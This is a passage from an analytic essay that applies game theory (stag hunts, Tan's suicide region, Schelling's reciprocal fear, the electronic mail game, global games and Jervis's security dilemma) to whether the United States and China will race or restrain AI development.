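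*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, turns the condition into a probability. Suppose that winning is worth W, a catastrophe costs D, and nothing changes if nobody builds. A country that builds alone, with a probability q of catastrophe, can expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, and the game is a stag hunt, when

q > W / (W + D).

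The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written that the logic of deterrence would fail for AGI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". That figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

The formula doesn't include the harm from losing the race, because a country whose rival has stopped won't lose. Ash also argued that a rival could build AGI in secret and win before anyone could respond, and the formula doesn't rule this out. A country that fears this has reason to doubt that its rival has stopped, and in a stag hunt that doubt can be enough to start a race. How confident a country must be that its rival will stop before it stops too depends on all four payoffs.

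Other writers also conclude that the game is a stag hunt, but with less calculation. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that AI isn't clearly an arms race, because going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, rely more on the gains from cooperation, which raise R, than on catastrophe. They also reject chicken, which they illustrate with the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* where two teenagers drive at a cliff and the first to swerve loses. They argue that AI isn't a prize only one side can enjoy, since anyone can run DeepSeek's open models. That is a fair point about today's commercial AI, but it wouldn't rule out chicken if two hurried superintelligence projects were much more dangerous than one.

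### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be for a state to do better by pausing than by racing. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused. Racing raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on B, the boost from cutting corners.

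Let k be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when

C ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−B))k − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is the better reply when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15)(e^B − 1)k − 1.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1, k = 0.5), with B set at 1.5 as in the paper's main example, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a burst of speed less decisive, so doubling that uncertainty in the model halves B and lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

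Suppose one state is ahead and would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses and the follower races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader has little to gain from more speed and a lot to lose in a catastrophe, while the follower's best hope is to cut corners. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". If the real race resembles this case, the United States, as the leader, would have reason to pause before China did, and persuading China would be the harder task.

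In this model, a state that pauses can still win the race safely. "Moratorium" therefore means something closer to careful development than to a ban. A pause that stopped work would put a state at a greater disadvantage if its rival kept going.

### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a shared danger doesn't slow the race however large it is. In this model, two states are close to deploying AGI and the first to do so takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and L the cost of a disaster to each state. Their expected payoffs are

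leader: πV − (1 − π)L − I

follower: −(1 − π)L.

The expected loss from disaster is the same for the leader and the follower, because the follower can't escape a catastrophe that the leader causes. When a state subtracts the payoff of following from the payoff of leading, this loss cancels, leaving πV − I. The risk of disaster therefore doesn't affect its choice between the two, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

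Suppose that V is 4, π is 80%, I is 1 and L is 20. The leader's expected payoff is −1.8 and the follower's is −4, so a state deploys even though it expects a loss. If L doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −5.8 and −8, and leading is still better by 2.2. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values of V, the prize, for which deploying first is better than following but still brings an expected loss. In this example it runs from 1.25 to 6.25, and doubling L raises the upper limit to 11.25. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the risk of disaster counts only against attacking.

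Tan and the trust-dilemma papers disagree because they compare different outcomes, though their mathematics is compatible. Katzke and Futerman compare racing alone (T) with joint restraint (R). Tan compares leading with following and includes no payoff for the case in which neither state deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, Tan's example becomes a stag hunt, because deploying alone (−1.8) is worse than mutual restraint but better than waiting when a rival is about to deploy (−4).

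They dispute whether joint restraint is still an option. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's own model starts with the race under way and assumes that the rival is accelerating. Tan's model fits late 2026 better in one respect, since both countries are building quickly, but a rival may still be far from deploying a decisive system. Tan accepts that a state that could reliably see its rival was nowhere near deployment could go back to weighing the costs and benefits of its own system. An American lead of six to nine months might give the United States some room to do so, at least until the race neared its end.

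The result also depends heavily on three other assumptions. The first is that the follower gets nothing, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly Chinese companies have copied American models. If the follower were sure of half the prize, there would be no reason to go first. The model also assumes that a second deployment adds no danger, because the game ends with the first one, unlike the continuing contest in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Finally, it assumes that a disaster would harm both states equally, though Tan says that their exposure probably differs.

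The two accounts make different predictions about a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan expects it to do little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by sharing the winner's gains or by making each state put up money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. By Tan's formulas, a penalty equal to L would stop a state from deploying at an expected loss. A penalty of twice L would make it count its rival's losses too, though no state could put up such a sum if the loss were global ruin. In the four-payoff game, an accident could slow the race by itself if it raised both governments' estimate of p enough to make joint restraint better than racing alone.

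### What each government believes about the danger

Governments act on their own estimates of p and p₂, and nobody can measure either in advance. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. This evidence ends in 2025 and is little guide to what Chinese leaders believe. Trump's remark in September 2026 that executives' calls for regulation were a "hoax" suggests the trend can reverse.

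The two governments' estimates may also differ. If American officials believe the 5% and 8% in the opening table and Chinese officials believe 15% and 18%, the Americans see a prisoner's dilemma, the Chinese see a stag hunt, and both countries race. If Chinese officials instead believe 15% and 25%, China holds back and the United States gets 4, the best outcome on its own estimate. Because the more frightened government gives way in this case, each side has a motive to sound less worried than it is and to suspect that the other's warnings are a tactic.

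A government may also think that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. In Tan's model, this belief adds L times the difference in safety to the value of going first. If American officials gave their own system an 80% chance of being safe and a Chinese system 60%, it would add 20 × 0.2, or 4. That is more than the cost of deploying, so they would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Greater fear of disaster makes such a government more eager to race, because it wants to stop a less careful rival from going first. If Chinese officials thought the same about American companies, both governments would race for the sake of safety.

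### A side that prefers an open race

All of this assumes that each government prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. A government that ranks the outcomes T > P > R > S has the opposite preference, and game theorists call this ordering deadlock. If a mutual race were worth 4 to the United States instead of 1, and the other payoffs stayed at 5, 3 and 0, an agreement on joint restraint would leave it worse off even if China kept every promise.

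Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out two considerations that could support this ranking. Faster progress would bring medical and economic benefits sooner, and safety researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to control them. In Conitzer's game, where the damage adds up, an r of 1/4 produces the same ranking. Both players start, and each gets 1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did.

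A large enough risk of catastrophe can turn deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma. In the example above, P falls below R once p₂ is over 5%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which this happens over many rounds. In a single round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. But a player who plays unsafe builds up a risk of losing everything, which the other player does not share. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of survival. The safe pair therefore does better once the risk of ruin from always playing unsafe passes about 13%.

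Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation is consistent with a preference for an open race, though he might also have said it to strengthen his bargaining position. If he does prefer a race, proof that China had slowed down would not persuade the United States to slow down too. American leaders would first have to decide that racing was more dangerous, or less rewarding, than they had thought.

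## How doubts about the other side's beliefs push both into racing

Two governments that both prefer joint restraint can still end up racing if each doubts what the other will do. The economist Thomas Schelling thought such doubt might feed on itself. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked whether a small chance of nuclear attack could grow because each side fears what the other fears. The paper begins with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but the householder may think that the burglar is about to shoot, or that the burglar thinks the householder is about to shoot, and so on. In Schelling's version for two armed states, which ends "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must", one state concludes that it must attack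 because it expects the other to.

Higher-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about the other side's beliefs, can give each side a reason to race even if American and Chinese officials all privately think a joint slowdown is best. That shared view could still fall short of common knowledge, which requires that both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If American officials suspect that Beijing doubts they want a slowdown, they have to expect Beijing to race, which gives them a reason to race too.

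### How sure a government has to be

Here is a stag hunt with simple numbers. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let q be the probability, as the Americans see it, that China will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4q to them, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is better when 4q is more than 2 + q, that is, when q is above two thirds. A government that is 60% sure its rival will restrain itself will therefore race, even though joint restraint is the outcome it likes best.

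For any stag hunt, the confidence needed is

q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

A side loses P − S if it holds back while its rival races, and R − T if it races while its rival holds back. The table applies the formula to the payoffs above and to some from earlier sections.

| Payoffs | T | R | P | S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stag hunt above | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| The same, with S lowered to −5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −5 | 88% |
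| Invented example in the RAND model, with danger c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last step | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

These numbers are only illustrations, but their sizes strongly affect what a government should do when it doubts its rival. On Katzke and Futerman's numbers, it should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. If it regards falling behind as a disaster, as in the second row, it should hold back only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too. Two analysts who agree that the AI race is a stag hunt can therefore give opposite advice if they use different numbers.

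### How a few committed racers can draw in everyone else

Suppose now that neither government knows exactly how much the other wants to race. We add a private amount, t, to each side's payoffs for racing, which might reflect national prestige, pressure from companies or a leader's temperament. Each government knows its own t, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be any value from −0.9 to 1.1, whatever its own t is.

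Racing is now worth 2 + q + t, so a government races if t is above 3q − 2. If it were certain that its rival would hold back, q would be 1, and it would race only if t were above 1. Governments that would race even then are committed racers, and they make up 5% of the possibilities. The rest are security seekers.

But each government knows there is a 5% chance that its rival is a committed racer, so q can't be higher than 95%. That lowers the cut-off to 0.85. A government with a t of 0.9 would have held back if it were sure its rival would too, but the 5% doubt is enough to make it race. Its rival can work this out, so q can't be higher than 87.5%, and the cut-off falls again.

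| Round of reasoning | Highest possible q | A government races if t is above | Share of types that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 95% | 0.85 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.63 | 24% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 5 | 59% | −0.22 | 66% |
| 6 | 34% | −0.98 | 100% |

By the sixth round the cut-off is below −0.9, the lowest value there is, and every type races. This includes a government that values racing alone at 2.1 and joint restraint at 4. There is a 90% chance that both governments are security seekers, and they race anyway. The rounds are steps in a line of reasoning, and neither side has yet seen the other do anything. (What governments infer from each other's actions is a separate process.)

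The share that races in each round is 5%, the share of committed racers, plus 1.5 times the share that raced in the round before. Because the multiplier is above 1, making committed racers rarer slows the spread of racing but doesn't stop it. If they were one in a thousand, over an equally wide range of t, it would take sixteen rounds instead of six for every type to race.

### What stops the chain

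The result changes if governments differ more, with t ranging evenly from −3 to 1.1. Committed racers are then 2.4% of types, and the multiplier falls to 0.73 because fewer types sit just below the cut-off in each round. The process stops at a cut-off of about 0.73, with 9% of types racing.

This is less reassuring than it looks because the wider range includes governments with t below −2, about a quarter of the total, which would hold back even against a rival certain to race. When t is spread evenly up to a top value of 1.1, the chain stops only if the range includes such governments. It is hard to imagine American or Chinese leaders knowingly letting the other country race alone.

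A different spread of t can stop the chain without them. Suppose 5% of governments have a t of 1.1 and the other 95% have a t of 0. The committed racers lower the cut-off to 0.85, as before, but no other type is above it, so nobody else has to race, though both governments could still do so if each expected the other to. The fear spreads when some governments are almost committed racers, and others are almost as keen as those.

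Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove this for arms races in general. Let c be what it costs a country to arm, d what it loses if it stays unarmed while its rival arms, and F(c) the share of countries whose cost is c or less. An arms race is certain, however rare the committed racers are, if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that a country can expect to lose at least as much by staying unarmed, if every country with a lower cost of arming arms, as arming would cost it. The country then arms too, and so does the one with the next higher cost. They assume that every country would arm against a rival that was sure to arm. Under that assumption, an even spread of costs always meets the condition, but it fails when low-cost countries are rare enough.

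They also find that the chain can't start if one side's preferences are common knowledge. If everyone knew that China's t was 0, for example, China would need to be 67% sure that the United States would hold back. It could be 95% sure, since only a committed racer would refuse to match its restraint. American security seekers could work this out and hold back as well. One government's openness could therefore be enough, but this would be hard to achieve because Beijing would have to convince Washington and know that it had succeeded.

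Schelling's answer to his question was more sceptical than the burglar story suggests. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side might also attack through error or irrationality, and both know how likely that is. If the chance is 20% for each, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both choose peace. If it is 80%, choosing peace is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Below the threshold of 50%, fear of the other side's fear gives neither side any further reason to attack, because each can see that the other has no reason to strike first.

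Schelling finds that two sides' fears can compound when their decisions respond to fear by degrees. In his first example, two nervous people with guns make each other more nervous. A divided government can behave similarly, because a little more alarm makes the faction in favour of attacking a little more likely to win the vote. His third example is a warning system. A radar crew that needs less evidence before reporting an attack will miss fewer planes but mistake more seagulls for planes, so the other side has more reason to fear a false alarm.

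American officials disagree about chip policy, and an alarming report about a Chinese model could strengthen those who want to move faster. If an intelligence agency required less evidence before reporting a secret Chinese breakthrough, it would also report more breakthroughs that hadn't happened. If American labs sped up in response, Chinese officials would have a real reason to worry.

Mutual fear doesn't always escalate, however. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, one side's aggression discourages the other's, as in the game of chicken that can arise when a second racer adds a lot of danger.

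### Why talk can help when nobody can enforce a promise

Game theorists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody. Such statements seem useless here, because every government wants its rival to hold back, so even a government committed to racing has reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that an honest scheme, in which the tougher governments say "hawk" and the rest say "dove", would fail. Calling oneself a hawk would frighten the other side into arming, and they prove that an arms race would be certain to follow.

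They find a stranger arrangement that does work. The governments keenest to arm, including every committed racer, say "dove" and then arm. The moderately keen say "hawk". The rest, a majority if committed racers are rare, also say "dove", but they arm only if the other side says "hawk".

If both governments say "hawk", both hold back, because each knows that a committed racer would have pretended to be a dove. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. Governments that are moderately keen to arm accept this because they care most about matching their rival, and by saying "hawk" they learn what the rival will do. Saying "hawk" also takes them out of the group that says "dove". These almost-committed racers had kept the chain of doubt going, so without them in the group, the sincere doves can trust each other.

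Without talk, the worked example gives every government the same best replies as a version of this model in which costs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, d is 3.1 and arming alone brings a gain of 0.1. Both sides would then always arm. When they can talk, 11% of governments are false doves, 27% say "hawk" and 62% are sincere doves. Both sides hold back 45% of the time, both arm 41% of the time, and a false dove arms against a sincere one in the other 14%. The chance of an arms race approaches zero as committed racers become rarer, though some sincere doves will always hold back while a false dove arms.

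Baliga and Sjöström give a historical example of each of the three roles. Churchill was a sincere dove when he proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany before the First World War, and Germany refused. Hitler was a false dove when he signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later reached successful arms control agreements with it. By the same reasoning, Trump, who said "whoever wins AI wins", might still accept a deal he trusted, and Xi, who called for keeping AI under human control, might be committed to racing.

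But the result holds only if a country that is arming cares very little whether its rival arms too. In the model, its payoff differs by only 0.1. In the stag hunt at the start of this section, a racing country gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if it doesn't. With a difference of 1, a country gains so much by posing as a dove that no division into these three groups is stable. If being first to AGI brings a large prize, the temptation to pose would be at least as strong. It is also always an equilibrium for both sides to ignore what the other says, and in a prisoner's dilemma talk achieves nothing.

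### Confirmations that never settle the matter

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows why the two governments could spend a very long time confirming that they have understood each other and still fall short of common knowledge.

Suppose only the American government can find out whether hurried AI is dangerous. If it is safe, racing is best for each side whatever the other does. If it is dangerous, the two sides are in the stag hunt described at the start of this section, and an automatic American system sends Beijing a warning. Beijing's system confirms receipt, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. On average, 99 messages get through before that happens.

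Assuming danger was no more likely than not to begin with, Beijing races if it receives no warning, because there is probably no danger. Suppose Washington sends a warning but receives no confirmation. Either the warning or the confirmation got lost. The warning is slightly more likely to be the one lost, at 50.3%, because the confirmation could get lost only if the warning had arrived. If the warning got lost, Beijing will race. Washington can therefore be at most 49.7% sure that Beijing will hold back. It needs to be 67% sure to hold back itself, so it races.

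Beijing is in the same position one step later. It has confirmed the warning and heard nothing more, so its confirmation probably got lost. If it did, Washington will race, so Beijing races too. The same reasoning applies at every step, so both sides race after 3 messages or 300, even though both know about the danger and know that the other knows.

The argument works only if a government needs more than 50% confidence. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, it needs only 33%, so 49.7% would be enough. But *Faulty Communication* reports that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players.

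A mediator can avoid the problem by informing both sides separately. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that the two sides can then coordinate if messages rarely fail. With the payoffs used here, restraint could work as long as fewer than a third of the messages failed, because a government that received the warning would need to be 67% sure that its rival had received it too. This suggests that a scientific body reporting a danger to Washington and Beijing at once would work better than a chain of diplomatic notes.

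Leaders in the same room don't need the chain, since each can see the other listening. But this only makes it common knowledge that a leader made a promise, and the other leader may still doubt as much as before that the promise was sincere.

### Private estimates of a shared danger

The two governments may also be unsure about something that affects them both, such as how dangerous a rushed AI system would be. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) analyses global games, in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the true payoffs.

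Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the idea with two investors, and their example also applies to two governments if restraint takes the place of investment. Racing is worth 0. Restraint is worth θ (theta) if the rival also holds back and θ − 1 if the rival races, so a higher θ makes restraint more attractive. If θ is above 1, restraint is best whatever the rival does, and if θ is below 0, racing is always best. If θ is between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt, which has two equilibria when both governments know θ exactly: both hold back, or both race.

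Small private errors in the governments' estimates leave only one possible outcome. A government with an estimate below 0 races. One with an estimate just above 0 thinks its rival's may well be below 0, so it races too, and so does one with a slightly higher estimate. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, where restraint is the safe choice. The two lines of reasoning meet at one half. A government with exactly that estimate thinks its rival's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so its expected gain from restraint, θ − ½, is zero. Therefore, however small the errors are, both governments hold back if their estimates are above one half and race if they are below it.

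For games with two players and two choices, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* (2024) says that each side generally does roughly what would be best if its rival were equally likely to make either choice. In the stag hunt at the start of this section, racing against such a rival is worth 2.5 and restraint is worth 2, so both sides would race. If restraint required less than 50% confidence that the rival would also hold back, both would hold back. By this rule, Katzke and Futerman's numbers lead to restraint, while the invented figures in the RAND model lead to a race.

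Better research on the danger might therefore help less than one would hope. It could move both governments past the cut-off by persuading them that the danger was greater, but more accurate estimates alone would not change the cut-off. Making it less bad to fall behind would lower the cut-off directly. In the stag hunt above, raising S from 0 to anything over 1 brings the confidence needed below 50%. Frelinger and Mueller's proposals to make the United States more resilient might make falling behind less bad in this way.

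It is unclear how much weight to put on the 50% rule. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner find in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that with more players or more than two choices, the outcome can depend on fine details of the errors. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* adds private signals about what the other side has seen, and finds that there is again more than one equilibrium if those signals are precise enough. Good intelligence about a rival's assessments could therefore make restraint possible again, but would not guarantee it.

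Public news differs from private estimates because each side knows the other has heard it. Morris and Shin note that financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker repeats what everybody knows. This can be rational, because each trader also learns what the other traders have just heard. Similarly, an AI accident that the whole world watched could change what both governments did, while the same facts in two secret briefings might change nothing, since neither government would know what the other had read. Public hostility has the same added effect. Chinese officials learn something about American intentions from an American speech about winning the AI race, and American officials learn what the Chinese now have reason to expect.

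### How many steps people actually take

These results assume that each side follows the reasoning to its end, which people seldom do. In one well-known game, everyone picks a number up to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random choices averaging 50 should pick 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22, and perfect reasoners would pick the lowest number allowed. Among students and newspaper readers, winning numbers have ranged from 13 to 24, so the average guess was between about 20 and 36. That is roughly what one would expect from people who take one to three steps of this reasoning.

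A few steps of reasoning can make a big difference in the worked example. A government with a t of 0 that allows for committed racers and then reasons two steps further expects its rival to race with a probability of 24%, so it holds back. After three steps the probability is 41%, and it races. If committed racers are only one in a thousand, the probability after three steps is less than 1%. Limited reasoning is therefore poor protection against racing unless governments think committed racers are very unlikely. American and Chinese officials probably put the chance of a committed racer on the other side higher than one in a thousand.

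Külpmann and Khantadze (2016) ran a laboratory test of how people coordinate without common knowledge. About 76% of their subjects made the choice that leads to the best joint outcome. Another 9% failed to coordinate because of what they believed the other player would do, and a further 9% because of their higher-order beliefs. The infinite regress therefore caused some failures, but no more than ordinary distrust did. In the stag hunt at the start of this section, restraint is the better choice against a rival who holds back 76% of the time. It would be the wrong choice if S were −5, because a government would then need to be 88% sure that its rival will hold back.

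Bosworth (2016), in *The importance of higher-order beliefs to successful coordination*, studied players' beliefs about each other's beliefs in a modified stag hunt. Players were more willing to cooperate when they believed that others expected them to. Those who learned that their partners thought them unlikely to cooperate behaved the same as those who knew nothing of their partners' opinion. Bosworth concludes that clearing up uncertainty about others' beliefs can bring large gains. If governments behave similarly, American officials could help by telling Beijing that they expect it to keep a limit, provided they really do. Admitting doubts would do little harm, because Beijing presumably suspects them already.

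Governments may behave differently from people in a laboratory, who risk only a few dollars and lose little by trusting the wrong partner. People also tend to treat a fact as common knowledge when they share only a few layers of it, even when the mistake costs them money. Officials in Washington and Beijing employ analysts to work out what the other side thinks, so they may follow the chain further. Military planners tend to prepare for the worst case, which can take them straight to the last row of the table. Schelling allowed for something like this when he wrote that people who vaguely sense that a situation is explosive may "respond by exploding", whether or not the logic is sound.

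## How defensive steps by each side confirm the other's fears

In Schelling's burglar story, two sides can reason themselves into a fight before either has moved. Once governments act, each also draws conclusions from what the other does, and a false conclusion can lead to behaviour that seems to confirm it. The sociologist Merton (1948) named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. People act on a false belief about a situation, and their actions make the belief come true. Merton's main example is a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within two days.

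Merton also mentions two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps bring war about. People who predicted the war can then cite events as proof that they were right all along. Merton calls this a "reign of error".

The belief that a rival will race is self-fulfilling only if it is false at the start and the rival would have held back if treated differently. In a prisoner's dilemma, the belief is already correct, because the rival will race whatever the other country does. Rendall and colleagues describe the self-fulfilling case when they write that China may not be racing at present but may feel compelled to if the story of an AI race takes hold.

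### One turn of the loop

Here is an invented example.

1. American officials fear that China will use AI to find flaws in the software that runs American power stations.
2. As a precaution, they build a large data centre and train a model to find the flaws first, so that engineers can fix them.
3. Chinese officials learn about the project. Chinese power stations run some of the same software, so the model could find flaws there too. The officials conclude that the United States is preparing an attack.
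4. China starts a secret project of the same kind.
5. American intelligence discovers it. The officials who warned about China seem to have been right, and they ask for a second data centre.

The belief that China would build such a system has come true. China still does not want to attack, but there is now much better evidence that it does.

The last step depends on the Americans not seeing the Chinese project as a response to their own. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how they could miss this. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too. It can then think of no innocent reason for the rival to object, so the objection looks like proof of aggression. For example, at a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to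 fear the treaty.

Such misreadings can fade. Jervis reports that by the 1970s most American decision makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack, and that 36% of military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive.

### The security dilemma

Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any other country's coast or cut off its trade, whether or not Britain wanted that ability. A spiral follows when each side takes the other's defensive steps as hostile and answers them in kind.

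Planners can make the problem worse by failing to consider the best outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

Jervis thinks the dilemma depends most on how much a state loses if it holds back and its rival doesn't (the payoff S). A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before responding. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe. But a state that feels safe because it is far stronger than its rivals gives them more to fear. A lead in AI large enough to reassure American officials could therefore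 alarm Chinese ones.

The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose a country can cancel each dollar its rival spends on attack by spending 50 cents on defence. If the United States adds $100 billion, China can restore its security with $50 billion, the United States can answer with $25 billion, and the spending soon levels off. If it takes $1.20 to cancel each dollar, the responses grow to $120 billion, $144 billion, $173 billion and so on, without limit.

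The other variable is whether outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If they can, a state that only wants security can protect itself without alarming anyone, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by what it buys. Jervis combines the two variables into four "worlds".

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive measures look alike | The most dangerous world, where even security seekers behave like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
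| Offensive and defensive measures look different | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | The most stable world |

Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds, partly because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage. Jervis thinks most of history has been closer to the world where defence has the advantage but defensive preparations are hard to tell apart from offensive ones.

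### Where AI falls

AI belongs in the top row because civilian and military systems overlap heavily. The same model may be able to both detect intrusions and carry them out. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, adds that outsiders don't know how armies will use AI or how powerful it will become. In the 1930s the great powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody was sure how they would work in battle until Germany overran Poland and France.

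Rendall and colleagues point out that an intelligence agency can count missiles but can only estimate what an AI system can do, and current tests are often wrong. Two governments may therefore reach different conclusions about which of them is stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

It's harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence. Some analysts think it will favour attackers, for example by helping them invent new biological weapons. In cybersecurity it could favour either side, because the owner of a system can use AI to find and repair its flaws, but an attacker needs only one system that nobody has repaired. The answer may also depend on what leaders believe, as it did before 1914.

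Some measures would worry a rival less than others. Jervis's Cold War example is the missile submarine. Land-based missiles could destroy the other side's missiles on the ground, so each new one was a threat. Submarine missiles were of little use against other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. The nearest equivalents in AI might be manual backup controls for a power grid, or better security for the files that contain a trained model. Missile defence is different, because a country that can protect its cities from retaliation is freer to attack. An AI system that made missile defence reliable would therefore be extremely threatening to a rival, even though it is defensive in the ordinary sense.

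The defence analyst Paul Scharre doubts that the competition counts as an arms race, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). AI is a general-purpose technology that has spread widely, and military spending on it has not grown at the abnormal rates that mark arms races. Scharre thinks the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. Though less severe than an arms race, a security dilemma is enough to produce a spiral in which each side's defensive steps confirm the other's fears.

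The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong of Fudan University described the same danger in May 2026, warning that if the two countries rely on better technology for safety, without common safety rules, both may end up less safe (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Precautions can also remove information that might calm a rival. Meserole points out that commercial trade lets each country see what the other's AI can do, so cutting it off leaves both guessing.

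### Why each side misreads the other

People tend to explain their own behaviour by their situation and other people's by character or intent. Merton illustrates this double standard with a mock conjugation: "I am firm, Thou art obstinate, He is pigheaded." An American official who approves a data centre knows about the budget fights, company lobbying and worrying intelligence report that led to it. The same official sees a Chinese data centre only from outside, where it can easily look like one step in a plan.

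The Tsinghua University security scholar Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the idea of a race leads policymakers to see even precautions as offensive moves, because it suggests that one country's gain must be the other's loss.

Officials could try to ease these fears by imagining the situation from the other side, which Abbe (2026) considers necessary but risky. American observers tend to project their own way of thinking onto the Chinese, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial and unequal. Imagining the rival's point of view can therefore make a conflict worse. For example, an official who already thinks China is aggressive may imagine an aggressive Chinese official in more detail.

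A self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people abandon the false belief that started it, and Merton thought that presenting the facts seldom makes them do so.

### A spiral without any bias

Even governments that weigh evidence correctly can frighten each other. If one side's act looks aggressive, the other reasonably concludes that the first side is more likely to be aggressive, and acts aggressively in return. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) analyze this spiral in *Cycles of Conflict*, building on work by Jervis and by the political scientist Andrew Kydd.

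Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is a committed racer and an 80% chance that it is a security seeker. Satellite images then show a burst of data-centre construction. A committed racer would certainly build this much. A security seeker might also do so, for commercial or defensive reasons, with a probability of 40%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that China is a committed racer is now

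0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 38%.

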